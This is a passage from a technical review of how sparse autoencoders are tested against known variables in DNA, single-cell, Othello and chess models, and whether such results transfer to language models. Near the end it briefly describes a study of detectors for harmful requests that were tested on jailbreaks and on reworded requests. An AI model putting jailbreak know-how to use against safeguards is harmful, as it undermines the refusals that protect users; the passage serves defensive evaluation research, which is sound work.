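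They advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree. This is a reasonable warning sign, but agreement between the methods is weak evidence of success, because all five missed the binding sites for SP1 and TBP.

Zhou and colleagues answer several objections to stricter testing. Some attribution methods have mathematical guarantees, for example that the scores add up to the change in the prediction, but these don't ensure that the highest scores mark a binding site. Accurate predictions don't ensure this either, because a model can predict well from GC content. Biologists who inspect results by eye tend to notice the cases that fit their expectations, and may accept a peak that is near the right site but not on it.

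Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should run computational checks first and use them to choose what to test in the laboratory. They value laboratory tests highly, but note that these are expensive and that researchers who test only their most promising results never learn how often the method fails. They also argue against relying on general benchmarks, because those based on images lack the short motifs and long-range dependencies of DNA.

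### 107,000 features in two models of single cells

Models of single cells work with gene activity instead of DNA sequence. Geneformer receives a cell's active genes ranked by activity, and scGPT receives the genes with their measured activity. Both learned from about 30 million cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

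These totals mostly reflect the size of the dictionaries. Kendiukhov gave the SAE for each of Geneformer's 18 layers 4,608 features, for a total of 82,944, and nearly all of them fire at least occasionally. Each layer has 1,152 dimensions, so it has at most four features per dimension, a ratio he chose. He concludes that the model represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, more than 70 per dimension, but he gets that figure by adding up the features from all 18 layers.

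To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes where it was strongest and tested whether they overlapped with known groups of genes more than expected by chance. He used five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulatory links. In each layer, between 29% and 59% of the features had at least one significant match. The average was 52% for Geneformer and 31% for scGPT.

This test is much easier to pass than coverage or F1. Suppose a pathway has 100 of a cell's 20,000 genes. A random list of 20 genes would contain 0.1 of them on average, and the chance of four or more is about 3 in a million. A feature with four pathway genes on its list could therefore get the pathway's label even if the other 16 genes don't belong to it. The labelled Geneformer features also had nearly eight labels each on average, so a match rarely identifies a single concept.

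Kendiukhov next switched off 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer. The effect on the model's output was typically 2.4 times as large for genes that fit the feature's label as for other genes. But the model has a separate position for each gene, and switching off a feature directly changes only the positions where it was active, so some of the difference would appear even if the model did nothing further with the feature. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which means no difference, though Kendiukhov had to run that test with the same artificial activity value for every gene.

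### Links inside the model and links between genes

Features that group related genes don't necessarily represent which gene controls which. Two genes can be active together because one regulates the other, because a third gene regulates both, or because both are typical of the same kind of cell. To separate these possibilities, Kendiukhov used experiments in which CRISPR interference had reduced the activity of one gene at a time.

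Silencing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of 48 transcription factors. If each test used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three such matches.

Kendiukhov then retrained the SAEs on cells from several tissues, and the number rose to 5 of 48. He takes this small improvement as proof that Geneformer, not the SAE, is the bottleneck. But in his breakdown, all three of the original factors lost their match and five others gained one, so no factor passed both times. The change looks like noise, so we can't use it to identify which part of the procedure failed. The test could easily have missed real regulatory knowledge, because on average only two or three features responded to each silenced gene and the database of known targets is far from complete.

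In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov looked for links between features by switching off one feature at a time and measuring how all the features in later layers changed. He found 96,892 links across four combinations of model, SAE and cells. In most cases, switching off the first feature weakened the second. This means the first feature normally strengthens the second, although Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory", which usually means the opposite.

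In the main experiments on each model, about 53% of the links between labelled features joined two with at least one label in common. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance. However, he chose well-labelled features as starting points, and some linked pairs share more than 100 labels, so sharing at least one is a very weak test. The overlap between the two models is more convincing, as they had 1,142 pairs of linked biological processes in common, compared with about 107 expected from shuffled labels.

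The links inside the models predicted what happens in real cells very poorly. Kendiukhov converted them into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of these with the silencing experiments. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between predicted and measured size was 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets responded more often than other genes did, but about 30 would pass the same threshold by chance.

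Even the 56.4% accuracy may not reflect any information about particular genes. If 80% of the predictions were for a decrease and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, unrelated predictions would be right $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$ of the time. The predictions should therefore be compared with a shuffled set that has the same proportions, rather than with a coin flip.

Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes are active together but very little about regulation, and suggests training them on the effects of silencing genes. The poor predictions support his conclusion, but he built them from each feature's strongest genes, and a list of genes that are active together doesn't show which of them does the regulating. The labels also favour familiar biology. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov,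 2026) exhaustively traced one Geneformer layer and found that 8 of the 20 most connected features had no label.

A simulation avoids the problem of incomplete labels. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells from a network of 128 genes in which they knew every regulatory link. They trained scGPT from scratch on these cells, added a second neural network that predicts the effect of changing a gene, and used an attribution method to estimate which genes influence which.

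The controls were randomly rewired networks in which each gene kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Judged against the full list of links, the influence of a gene's normal activity on the predictions matched the real network modestly but significantly better than the rewired ones. This influence did not show whether a link increases or decreases activity. The simulated data revealed the network much more clearly than the model did, so the model had missed much of the information about the network in the data.

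Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imitated the incomplete knowledge available for real cells by revealing only the links to the six genes that responded most to each change. The attribution scores still beat two simpler controls, one with random target genes and one that mixed up which gene had been changed, but they no longer did significantly better on the real network than on the rewired ones. Only this last comparison, the strictest control, showed that the scores had picked out the genes that responded strongly to each change without distinguishing the changed gene's direct targets from the rest.

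## Finding out why a known variable was missed

A low score for a known variable doesn't show which part of the experiment failed, and there are four main possibilities. The model may never have learned the variable, or it may code the variable in a different form from the label. The dictionary may have split the variable into pieces or merged it with something else. Or the label may be wrong. When the SAE features of single-cell models matched the targets of very few transcription factors, Kendiukhov blamed Geneformer rather than the SAE, but the evidence was too noisy to tell which was responsible.

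### Tests to run, in order

Before looking for any of these causes, researchers should check the scoring program by giving it perfect features, made from the labels. These should score 1. In Othello they would have scored 0.667 for coverage, because of the averaging error that Cao and colleagues found.

The next step is to train a linear probe for the variable on the trained model and another on a model with random weights. If the probe does far better on the trained model, the model has learned the variable in a form that an SAE could in principle find. If the linear probe does badly on the trained model, a probe with a hidden layer may still succeed, which suggests that the variable needs to be coded differently. If that probe also fails, the model probably never learned the variable.

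If a linear probe finds the variable, the dictionary may be at fault, which researchers can check with a *joint fit*. They train a classifier on only the *k* most useful features and raise *k* from 1. A jump in F1 at a small *k* means that the dictionary has split the variable across several features. If F1 stays low, the dictionary has merged the variable with another or left it out. Researchers have to keep *k* small, because a classifier that uses thousands of features is just another probe. The classifier should also beat the same kind of classifier trained on a dictionary with a random encoder, since Korznikov and colleagues showed that even such a dictionary can do fairly well with five features.

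The last test is independent relabelling. Suppose a feature fires 100 times and the variable is labelled present in 60 of those cases. An expert who doesn't know what the feature is supposed to detect checks the other 40 against a separate source and finds the variable in 30 of them, which raises precision from 0.60 to 0.90. The expert should also check cases where the feature was off, because relabelling only the false alarms can raise a score but never lower it. In biology, this test should come before anyone concludes that a model never learned a variable, since bad labels also make probes unreliable.

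| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Linear and flexible probes both fail, even with checked labels | The model never learned the variable |
| Only the flexible probe succeeds, and new labels make the linear probe succeed too | The model codes the variable differently |
| The linear probe succeeds, and a few features together do much better than one | The dictionary split the variable |
| The linear probe succeeds, but no small group of features does | The dictionary merged the variable or left it out |
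| Many of the feature's apparent errors turn out to be correct | The labels are wrong or incomplete |

### A black disc on C3

Suppose the best SAE feature for "there is a black disc on C3" has an F1 of about 0.5 in the Othello model trained on random games. A linear probe does badly at telling black discs from white ones but a nonlinear probe does well, so the problem is probably how the variable is coded. Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "theirs" fixes it. With these labels, Cao and colleagues' linear probe classified 99.4% of squares correctly.

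The best single features still fall short of that. With the averaging error corrected, Karvonen and colleagues' best coverage on Othello was about 0.78, while their board reconstruction, which pools many features, reached 0.95. Most of the remaining gap for a typical square therefore comes from splitting. A joint fit for C3 would show whether that square is typical.

Even here the labels need checking. An Othello player with no legal move must pass, but the game records don't mark passes, so two consecutive moves can belong to the same colour. A program that worked out whose turn it was by counting moves would then swap "mine" and "theirs" for the rest of the game, making a perfect feature look completely wrong. Cao and colleagues avoided this by replaying every game under the rules. They also found that one of their game collections had lost many games when someone cut the file to a fixed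 size. By symmetry, a quarter of the games should open with E6, but only 10.8% do. A feature's score for one square could therefore differ from its score for the mirror-image square because of the missing games, not because of the model or the SAE.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

*Splitting* occurs when an SAE represents one variable with several narrower features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Suppose these three fire on 50%, 30% and 20% of all base64 text and never on other text. The best single feature then has an F1 of 0.67 for detecting base64, the best two together have 0.89, and all three have 1.

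*A is for Absorption* (2024) used such jumps to detect splitting in SAEs for Gemma 2, with the first letter of a word as the known variable. Going from one feature to two raised F1 sharply for words beginning with L but hardly changed it for words beginning with N.

*Absorption* occurs when a specific feature stops a general one from firing. Suppose a model represents the word "lion" as the sum of two directions at right angles, "starts with L" and "lion", each with strength 1. As with the pawn and the knight in chess, one feature that combines the two directions incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that also contains the "starts with L" direction, and a general feature that fires on words beginning with L except "lion".

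Absorption is easy to overlook because it barely lowers the average score. If 1,000 words in a sample begin with L, and features for five common words that occur 40 times each have absorbed the general "begins with L" feature, the general feature still fires on the other 800. Its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89, even though it misses every occurrence of the five words, one of which is "lion". Adding the "lion" feature to a joint fit raises F1 only to 0.91, so absorption shows up as many small gains. A better check is to list the missed cases and see whether they have something specific in common, and whether another feature with a similar vector fires on them. In this example, the general and "lion" vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

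*Merging* puts two variables into one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer features than the model has concepts will mix concepts that tend to occur together. The cause is the reconstruction error and not the sparsity penalty, as a small example shows. Suppose White has castled in 40% of positions and has a rook on e1 in a quarter of those, but never has a rook there otherwise. The model represents the two facts by directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles, each with strength 1, and the dictionary has only one feature to spare for both. If its vector is $\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v$, the part of the activations it can reproduce is

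$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

This is largest at an angle of about 17°, where the vector is $0.96u + 0.29v$. The average error is then 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the correct direction $u$. The merged feature still detects castling perfectly, but for the rook it has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, and no other feature can help detect it. A probe on the original activations would find the rook easily.

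The sparsity penalty can also make a dictionary merge variables, even when it has enough features to represent them separately. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two at a time. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. If the shapes are equally common, each of the three blue features has a recall of one third and an F1 of 0.5 for "blue", and together they have an F1 of 1. In a joint fit this looks exactly like splitting, because merging two variables into combinations also splits each of them.

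### Different seeds and sizes

If a dictionary contained the model's own list of concepts, retraining it should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features to maximise average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors and the two decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear descriptions that predicted well when the feature would fire.

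That is a much worse result than the 75% average reappearance rate Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. The pairing method can't explain the difference, since both studies tried alternatives and got almost the same matches. Dictionary size may explain part of it. Gerasimov and colleagues used 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Overlap also fell when more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

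Most features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between, so the 75% average isn't the chance that a given feature will reappear. If a variable's feature is in the group that rarely reappears, training three more SAEs probably won't recover it.

The information may still be there, however. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE together cover nearly the same part of the activation space as those of another. That part has fewer effective dimensions than the part covered by stable features (about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, compared with 80%). Each run seems to produce different axes for the same region, so a variable with no single matching feature in any run could still pass a joint fit in all of them.

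Changing the dictionary size has a similar effect. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked that information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information in another form, and the information is now added twice. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

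Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of a large SAE, and found that many features break down into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. They conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. For a missed variable, this means trying several sizes before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

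### The shape of a concept

A given kind of SAE will miss some variables, however large it is. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design's encoder limits where in the activation space a feature can fire, and so which concepts the SAE can isolate.

| Design | Where a feature can fire | Concepts it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold) | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
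| TopK | Where it is among the *k* strongest | Those that need more than *k* features |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those that distance doesn't separate |

Hindupur and colleagues tested the flat-boundary limit on clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line could easily separate a cluster from the rest if it was far from the centre, but not if it was near the centre. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had features with an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster, but none above 0.5 for an inner one. We would expect this ceiling if the feature fired on three equally large clusters at once, since its precision would then be one third.

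A game could easily contain such a variable. If a chess model encodes the move number as a position along a line, no single boundary separates moves 10 to 20 from all the others, so a linear probe for that range would fail. A flexible probe would succeed, and the earlier tests would therefore detect the problem.

To test TopK, Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more features when a cluster needed them. This may matter in Othello, where the number of discs grows throughout the game but *k* stays fixed.

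Their own design, SpaDE, replaces the usual encoder with distances to learned points $w_i$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\, d(x)\big), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|^2.$$

Sparsemax turns a list of numbers into strengths that add up to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE had perfect features for both the inner and the outer cluster, and the best single features of the four designs on a set of ten image classes. But Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas the pieces on a board are present together. They present SpaDE as an example of designing for a known geometry, not as the best SAE in general.

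Some concepts form a curve, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to represent such a shape. It can have a small group of features whose vectors span the plane containing the circle, or many features that each correspond to a point on the circle. Both preserve the same information, but only the second dictionary would have a feature for Tuesday.

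### Data in which the model can't be at fault

Artificial activations don't come from a trained model, so a missed variable can't be explained by a model's failure to learn it. The standard version of *SynthSAEBench*, built by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 true directions in a 768-dimensional space. About two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies of general and specific concepts, and on average 34 are active at a time.

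Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1 of the SAEs, about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few features alone, then from a larger group, and so on. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that current SAEs would fall short even if every concept were represented as a direction, so researchers can't attribute the shortfall only to the linear representation hypothesis being wrong.

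Reconstruction was again a poor predictor of F1 score. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, explained the most variation but had poor F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also put the directions into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap more. These SAEs then explained even more of the variation, but their F1 scores fell because they were using accidental overlaps to reconstruct the activations.

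The figure of 0.88 averages over the SAE's features, each scored against the true direction closest to it. A direction that no feature resembles therefore doesn't lower the score, so the figure isn't comparable to coverage in chess. The SAEs also had only 4,096 features for 16,384 directions, which encourages merging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this because they believe SAEs for language models are always too narrow. They also had to guess how strongly concepts in a real model overlap and correlate, so the benchmark can't show what share of the misses in a real model the SAE causes.

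### Missed cases and duplicates

Recall is usually impossible to compute on language models, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) offer a substitute in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give 15 short texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, ask it for ten similar ones, and measure how many of the new texts also activate the feature. They tested features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2, and 1,347 of those tested had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth.

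Poor imitations don't explain the failures. People who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the imitations that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from real examples, and they rated 83% of the real examples the same way. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four-fifths of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or didn't activate on shortened texts, so the failure rate for the whole dictionary could be quite different.

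This test can detect absorption but not splitting. For example, a feature for digits in base64 text would fire on every new text containing them and get a perfect score, though it misses most base64 text. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider, which fits the finding that wider SAEs have more absorption.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for problems hidden by averaging over all of an SAE's features. In SAEs with thousands of features, the ten that fired most often typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation, and in some SAEs for over 30%. The features with the largest shares of activation were harder to describe and more often had near-duplicates (features with almost the same vector). An ordinary average gives these features no more weight than ones that almost never fire. Coverage doesn't detect duplicates, because a variable scores the same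 whether it has one feature or two identical ones.

### Features without a label

A feature that matches no known variable may be a discovery, an artefact or a gap in the database. Kendiukhov switched off all 4,065 regularly active features in one layer of Geneformer, one at a time, and counted how many features in three later layers changed. The average feature affected 343 others, while 72 features affected more than 1,000 each. Of the 20 features that affected the most others, 8 had no annotation in any of three databases.

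The post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* concludes from this that the features that matter most are disproportionately unlabelled, but the most connected features were labelled about as often as the rest. Across the whole layer, 46% of features were unlabelled, so we would expect about 9 of 20 chosen at random to be unlabelled.

The finding does show that researchers miss unlabelled hubs when they choose features by their labels. Kendiukhov's earlier study traced only 30 features per layer, picked from those with the most annotations. A study designed this way will report that the model's most important features all correspond to textbook biology, however many unlabelled hubs there are. Researchers can avoid this by choosing features at random or by their effect on the model, and looking up the labels afterwards.

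We can learn little about an unlabelled feature from the fact that it is active together with labelled ones. In Kendiukhov's catalogue, 95 to 98.5% of the unlabelled features belonged to groups that also contained labelled features. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together covered 96 to 99.5% of its features, so almost any feature would have shared a group with a labelled one. Kendiukhov acknowledges this.

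To rule out an artefact, researchers can check whether the feature tracks a technical variable, such as the total activity measured in a cell or the length of a sequence, and whether a similar feature appears in a model with random weights. The database probably has a gap if a separate database has the missing label, as InterPro did for one of Simon and Zou's protein features. To claim a discovery, researchers need to write down a prediction and then test it in a new experiment.

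A feature's label also may not describe what the feature represents. The fifth most connected feature in Geneformer is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", but the cells came from K562, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. The feature presumably responds to genes that the database lists under herpes but that also have other roles.

### A matching feature with no effect

Suppose an SAE has a feature that detects a knight on f3 almost perfectly, and switching that feature off doesn't change the moves a chess model proposes. The model may still use the knight's position, because the edit may not have removed that information.

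The simplest check is to run the probe again after the edit. If the model represents the knight with strength 4, and the feature has strength 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the true direction, switching the feature off removes only 1 of the 4. The probe will still detect the knight, and the model can still use it. Near-duplicates of the kind Zhang and Wang describe also leave the knight detectable, so researchers should switch them off too.

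If either of two features can do the same job alone, removing one has little effect, but removing both has an effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov looked for this pattern in Geneformer by removing groups of three related features. Of 5,000 effects on later features, only 7 were clearly larger than the sum. On average, removing two features had 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. He calls this redundancy, but it isn't evidence that the features can replace one another. The three features came from layers 0, 5 and 11, and removing an early feature may already weaken the later ones, so that removing those too would add little.

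The choice of test positions matters too. A knight on f3 makes no difference to the next move if the player has to answer a check on the other side of the board, so a fair test uses positions in which the model was about to move that knight.

If the probe no longer finds the knight in those positions but the model still moves it, the model must be getting the knight's location some other way. Later layers might work it out again from the list of moves, for example. The feature would still accurately record what that layer contains, and researchers could use it to read the board, but they would be wrong to cite it as the reason for the model's move.

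## What a result in a game or a genome says about a language model

Most people who test SAEs on chess or proteins want to know whether to trust them on language models. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The method recovers the known variables in some domain, such as chess.
2. Language models resemble the models in that domain in the respects that decide whether the method works.
3. So the method can be trusted on language models.

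Scores on games, proteins and DNA are evidence only of how well a method works in those domains. Applying the result to language models requires separate evidence. A success carries over only if language is no harder for the method than the test domain, and a failure only if language is no easier.

### How language models differ

The most obvious difference is size. The 8-layer chess model and the original Othello model have activations of 512 numbers, while even Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has activations of 2,304. Size is a weaker objection to tests in biology, because Evo 2 has up to 40 billion parameters and ESMC has 6 billion.

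A model's size affects how many of its parts are at work at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models must keep on each word fragment to hold the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9% or less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A method that explains a prediction by listing the active parts could therefore give a manageable list for a small model and one too long to use for a large model.

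The number of concepts a model represents matters because researchers designed SAEs to undo superposition. Nobody knows this number for a language model. A linear description of the Othello board uses 192 directions, but 128 independent ones are enough because each square is always in exactly one of three states. A model with 512 dimensions could therefore store the whole board without overlap, so success on Othello is weak evidence that an SAE can separate overlapping concepts. Chess is a better test, since its 768 piece variables can't all have independent directions in 512 dimensions.

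Frequency is a bigger problem. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so the average piece variable is true in at most about 4% of positions. Many concepts in language are far rarer, and Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data that most SAE designs recover almost only the most frequent directions. So an SAE could do well on chess pieces and still miss a concept that occurs once in a million words.

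Researchers can list every variable that describes a chess position, but they can't do this for language. Still, some variables in language are known, such as the first letter of a word or the language of a text. Researchers can test a method on these without having to argue that results from another domain apply to language. But these variables are simple, and a method that finds them may not find more complex ones, such as whether a model is being deceptive.

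Games are better for testing how a method handles context, because a chess model has to work out from the whole list of moves whether a knight is on f3. Language adds a further difficulty, since a few extra words can reverse how a passage should be classified. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such changes in a 2025 test of detectors for harmful requests. They took harmful requests and added an instruction to count the words, which made the requests harmless but left the original text in place. A feature for dangerous topics would fire on both versions.

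The last difference is in the geometry of how models represent concepts. Linear probes can recover almost the whole board from a model's activations, so board games suit methods that look for one direction per concept. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and concepts can take more complicated shapes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes vision models in which "rabbit" takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Balsam expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a network. We don't know how many concepts in language models have such shapes, so we can't say how often a method that works on board squares would encounter them.

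### Is a failure more informative than a success?

Language looks harder than a board game in most of these respects. This is why people often claim that failure on a simple system is strong evidence against a method, while success proves little.

Whether that is right depends on the test. Let $a$ be the probability that a method that works on language passes the test, and $b$ the probability that a method that doesn't work passes it anyway. A pass multiplies the odds that the method works by $a/b$, and a failure divides them by $(1-b)/(1-a)$. The failure is more informative when

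$$\frac{1-b}{1-a} > \frac{a}{b}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad b(1-b) > a(1-a).$$

The common claim that a failure is stronger evidence than a pass is right for easy tests but wrong for hard ones. It holds when the pass rate of methods that don't work is closer to one half than the pass rate of methods that do. Suppose we start with even odds that a method works. If 90% of working methods pass an easy test, along with 60% of the others, a pass raises the probability that the method works to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. If 40% of working methods pass a hard test, along with only 5% of the others, a pass raises the probability to 89%, but a failure lowers it only to 39%.

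Finding the pieces on a chessboard should be an easy test for SAEs, since linear probes do it almost perfectly. Single SAE features did poorly, but many together recovered most of the position. Smith and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a language model. Their linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on new datasets and new *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

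This is the best example of a failure that carried over from chess to language models. In both cases the information was easy to read from the activations, but no single feature captured it. The parallel isn't complete, because the language features did worst on unfamiliar kinds of input, and Karvonen and colleagues didn't test their chess features on unfamiliar kinds of games.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a result similar to the one on harmful requests. It compares classifiers built on SAE features with simple baselines on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. The tests included conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few training examples or wrong labels, but the SAE classifiers did not consistently beat the baselines.

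Other failures don't carry over to language models. The model may never have learned the variable, as with the Othello variant whose board it rarely needed in training, or the labels may use the wrong coding. In those cases the failure isn't evidence about the method. A method can also show no benefit because it solves a problem that the small model doesn't have, which would make the method look ineffective even if it works.

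### Matryoshka SAEs on chess and on language

A new SAE design may have run into exactly this problem. *Matryoshka SAEs*, which did best among SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, come from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The design, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains smaller dictionaries inside the full one. The main part of the loss is

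$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features. For Gemma-2-2B, $M$ contained five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536.

The aim is to prevent absorption. Suppose the first 2,048 features include the general feature for "starts with L" but not the "lion" feature. If the general feature stopped firing on "lion", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, and the loss would rise. So the general feature keeps firing, and the "lion" feature only has to add what is missing.

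Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on the chess model, using coverage and board reconstruction as metrics. They found no clear difference between these and standard, p-annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs with up to about 150 active features. With more, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse. They suggest this may be because 150 active features are a large share of the model's 512 dimensions. They then based their main analysis on Gemma-2-2B because they were mainly interested in large language models.

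On Gemma the difference was large. The table compares two SAEs with 40 active features on average.

| Measure on Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Matryoshka SAEs also did better on two tests that remove the features linked to a concept, and their features were about as easy to describe. Training took about 50% longer.

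Anyone who had relied on the chess scores would have passed over a design with a tenth of the absorption. The scores probably missed this difference because the chess variables form a flat list. "A knight on f3" isn't a special case of another variable on the list, the way "lion" is a special case of "starts with L". Absorption also barely lowers a general feature's F1, so coverage changes little.

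However, absorption doesn't explain everything. Matryoshka SAEs should also be less likely to merge concepts that occur together, and on Gemma their dictionary vectors did overlap less. Chess dictionaries have many features for combinations of pieces, so less merging should have raised coverage, but coverage didn't rise noticeably. Perhaps the chess model itself represents combinations.

Matching the settings of the two tests wouldn't be easy either. On Gemma, 40 active features equal 1.7% of the number of dimensions. The same share of 512 dimensions is about 9 features, far fewer than the number of pieces on most chessboards.

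Rankings of SAE designs can change with dictionary size, even within one language model. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on Gemma. As the dictionaries grew, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse. A comparison using only small dictionaries would have understated the Matryoshka advantage, and the chess dictionaries of Karvonen and colleagues had only 4,096 or 8,192 features.

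Tests with known answers are still worth using despite the chess result. The artificial data on which Matryoshka SAEs did best includes hierarchies, and researchers could add hierarchies to the chess list too, by including general variables such as "f3 is occupied" alongside specific ones such as "a white knight is on f3". That would be a fairer test of Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep general features intact.

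### How reliable are the language benchmarks?

Testing whether rankings carry over from games to language requires a dependable ranking on language. Chanin examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard suite, which Bussmann and colleagues had used. The two tests that remove features were the least dependable, so the Matryoshka SAEs' wins on them are weak evidence that these SAEs are better.

In *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with only female nurses and male professors, remove the features most closely linked to gender, and check how much the classifier improves on balanced data. In *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), they remove the features linked to one class, such as nurses, and check that the classifiers for other classes still work.

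Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and compared their test scores with how closely their dictionary vectors matched the true directions. With 10 features removed, the rank correlation was -0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. With 500 removed, SCR's correlation was -0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Probing with a few features tracked SAE quality much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved concepts the SAEs had enough capacity to learn.

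Chanin didn't examine the absorption test, because it measures one particular fault rather than overall quality. The absorption result therefore doesn't depend on the two unreliable tests. The difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is also too large to dismiss easily as noise.

Test rankings are less consistent when the SAEs are more similar. The rankings from different tests had a correlation of 0.44 with one another for four very different SAEs on Gemma, but only 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design. On several tests, the top-ranked SAE was different in each of three training runs.

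This limits what any comparison between games and language can show. Let $R$ be a test's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between SAEs. If the errors in the two tests are independent, then approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{game}}\, R_{\text{language}}}.$$

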